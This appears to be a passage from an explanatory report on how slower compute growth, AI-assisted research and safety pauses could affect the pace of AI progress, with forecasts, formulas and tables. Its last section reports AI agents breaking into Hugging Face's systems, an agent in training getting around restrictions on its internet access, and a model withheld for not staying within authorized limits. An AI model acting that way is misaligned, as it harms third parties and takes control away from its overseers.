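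That dependence might weaken if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to train such models. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work in small training runs, as those at universities already do.

### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues forecast the *time horizon* of AI agents, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is how long a software task can be, measured by the time a human would need to do it, for an agent to complete it with a given reliability, usually 50%. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

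In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

They estimate γ at about 0.45. They also assume that efficiency improves only as fast as experimental compute allows, so slower compute growth reduces both terms in the brackets. If compute growth slowed from quadrupling to doubling every year, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

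As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Training methods were largely the same within each family. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, roughly as their model predicts. They don't consider the comparison decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off among the largest models.

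OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget show growth slowing from about 2028. Under those projections, the model predicts the longest delays for long tasks and high reliability, because the slowdown begins before AI can do such tasks or become that reliable.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
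| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

The same reasoning applies to Epoch AI's forecast that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to 2035. Compute would then take ten years to grow as much as it would have grown in five. If growth in the time horizon slowed in proportion, it would take until about 2035 to reach the level otherwise expected in 2030.

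Both forecasts assume that experimental compute limits research. When Whitfill and colleagues included the contribution of human researchers, halving compute growth slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45%, only slightly less than the 50% without them. The model excludes the case in which AI researchers greatly speed up progress on existing chips.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published by Sevilla and colleagues in August 2024, examined whether power, chip production, data and unavoidable delays within the computation would stop training runs from growing fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 calculations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder reported that the paper identified power and chip production as the biggest obstacles. Those are the main shortages in 2026.

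The largest data centers are growing roughly fast enough for such a run. Colossus 2 had almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents in late November 2026. If each performs 10^15 calculations a second and the site achieves 30% of its peak speed, it could complete about 10^28 calculations in nine months. The 2030 run would require 19 times as many. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, a large enough data center would open in spring 2029 and could finish the run in early 2030. If capacity doubles every nine months, the recent pace for chip sales, the run would finish in late 2030.

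Running chips for longer won't add much more training compute. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. Companies are likely to reach that limit around 2027, and would then need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

Training runs may have grown more slowly than the hardware. With fourfold yearly growth since GPT-4, a run would reach about 3 × 10^27 calculations by late 2026, but Ostrovsky estimates about 10^26 for a recent leading model. Estimates for recent models are very uncertain. The forecast was also about what would be feasible, and companies may have had better uses for the chips, such as experiments and post-training.

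### AI research on existing hardware

People who expect AI to improve faster than new computing capacity can be built usually point to recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI helps develop better AI. If the loop were strong enough, it could speed up progress without any new chips.

The best evidence that AI already speeds up research comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's benchmark index, improvement was 1.9 times as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident the cause wasn't faster growth in training compute.

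METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). By that estimate, AI assistance added about 70% to the earlier pace. Employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. The index may also exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

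Outsiders can't verify most of this, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

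METR's findings count against the strictest version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which progress can't accelerate unless research compute does. They don't show what would happen on fixed hardware, because Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year. The finding about training compute also doesn't establish how much compute Anthropic used for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues address the fixed-hardware case directly. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if compute and the number of human researchers stopped growing. The answer depends on a product of three quantities, which has to exceed one:

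loop strength = return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency

The return to research compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research inputs. The paper assumes that both have tripled each year, so the return is 1. It puts the gain from a tenfold increase in efficiency at about 15 ECI points, or about 6.5 points per unit of the natural log of efficiency. For the product of these two numbers and the proportional increase in research effort per ECI point to exceed one, each additional point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to raise Anthropic's research effort by more than about 15%.

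Claude models improved by 16 points after February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. The paper spreads this fourfold gain over the 16 points to get a rough estimate of the actual gain, about 9% a point. The loop strength is then about 0.56, so a 10% improvement in efficiency would lead to another of about 5.6%, then one of 3.2%, and the gains would die out.

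This conclusion depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. The table shows the results for different rates and for a twofold productivity gain, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey. The calculations still assume that research inputs triple each year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Loop strength if AI doubles productivity | Loop strength if AI quadruples productivity |
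|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most favorable combination exceeds one. That combination is probably too favorable, because Cunningham and colleagues think engineers overstate their gains and because research inputs may have grown faster recently. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each ECI point to rise, so the loop could become self-sustaining later.

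### How experiments could become the limit

AI systems that do research need chips, and so do the experiments they design. If the number of chips is fixed, using more of them to run these systems leaves fewer for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Whether scarce computing capacity limits progress depends on how well additional thinking can replace additional experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use data from AI companies to make two estimates, which give opposite answers. In the simpler estimate, research labor easily replaces compute. The second accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models, and there the two hardly replace each other. If the second estimate is right, a company with a million AI researchers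 and no additional chips would make little extra progress. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data are limited.

Human work could also remain a limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how much research a company could do if AI performed a share α of the tasks and had unlimited compute:

maximum research = human researchers' output without AI ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

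Here σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. At 0, it can't. If AI performs 90% of tasks, research can increase at most tenfold when σ is 0 and 100-fold when σ is 0.5. If AI performs 99%, the limits are 100-fold and 10,000-fold. These limits disappear only when AI can perform every task, and limited compute may hold research back well before then.

Early experiments with AI agents suggest diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but stopped making much progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors could keep making improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed.

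AI may also improve only some parts of model development. If two processes each take half of the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls by only 45%. The Epoch AI researcher Phil Trammell adds that even millions of virtual researchers might progress slowly, because someone has to divide the work among them and combine the results.

### Pauses and withheld models

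Safety concerns also delayed AI research in 2026, at companies that had both chips and ideas. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its *reinforcement learning*, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

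OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent it was training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause other training of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

These pauses were short compared with the years it takes to build a fab or get a grid connection, but during them, more chips would not have made the affected models arrive any sooner. A broader slowdown could have a larger effect. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

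A company can also finish a model and decide not to release it. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. A company that withholds a model from users may still use it in research. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased when METR examined them.
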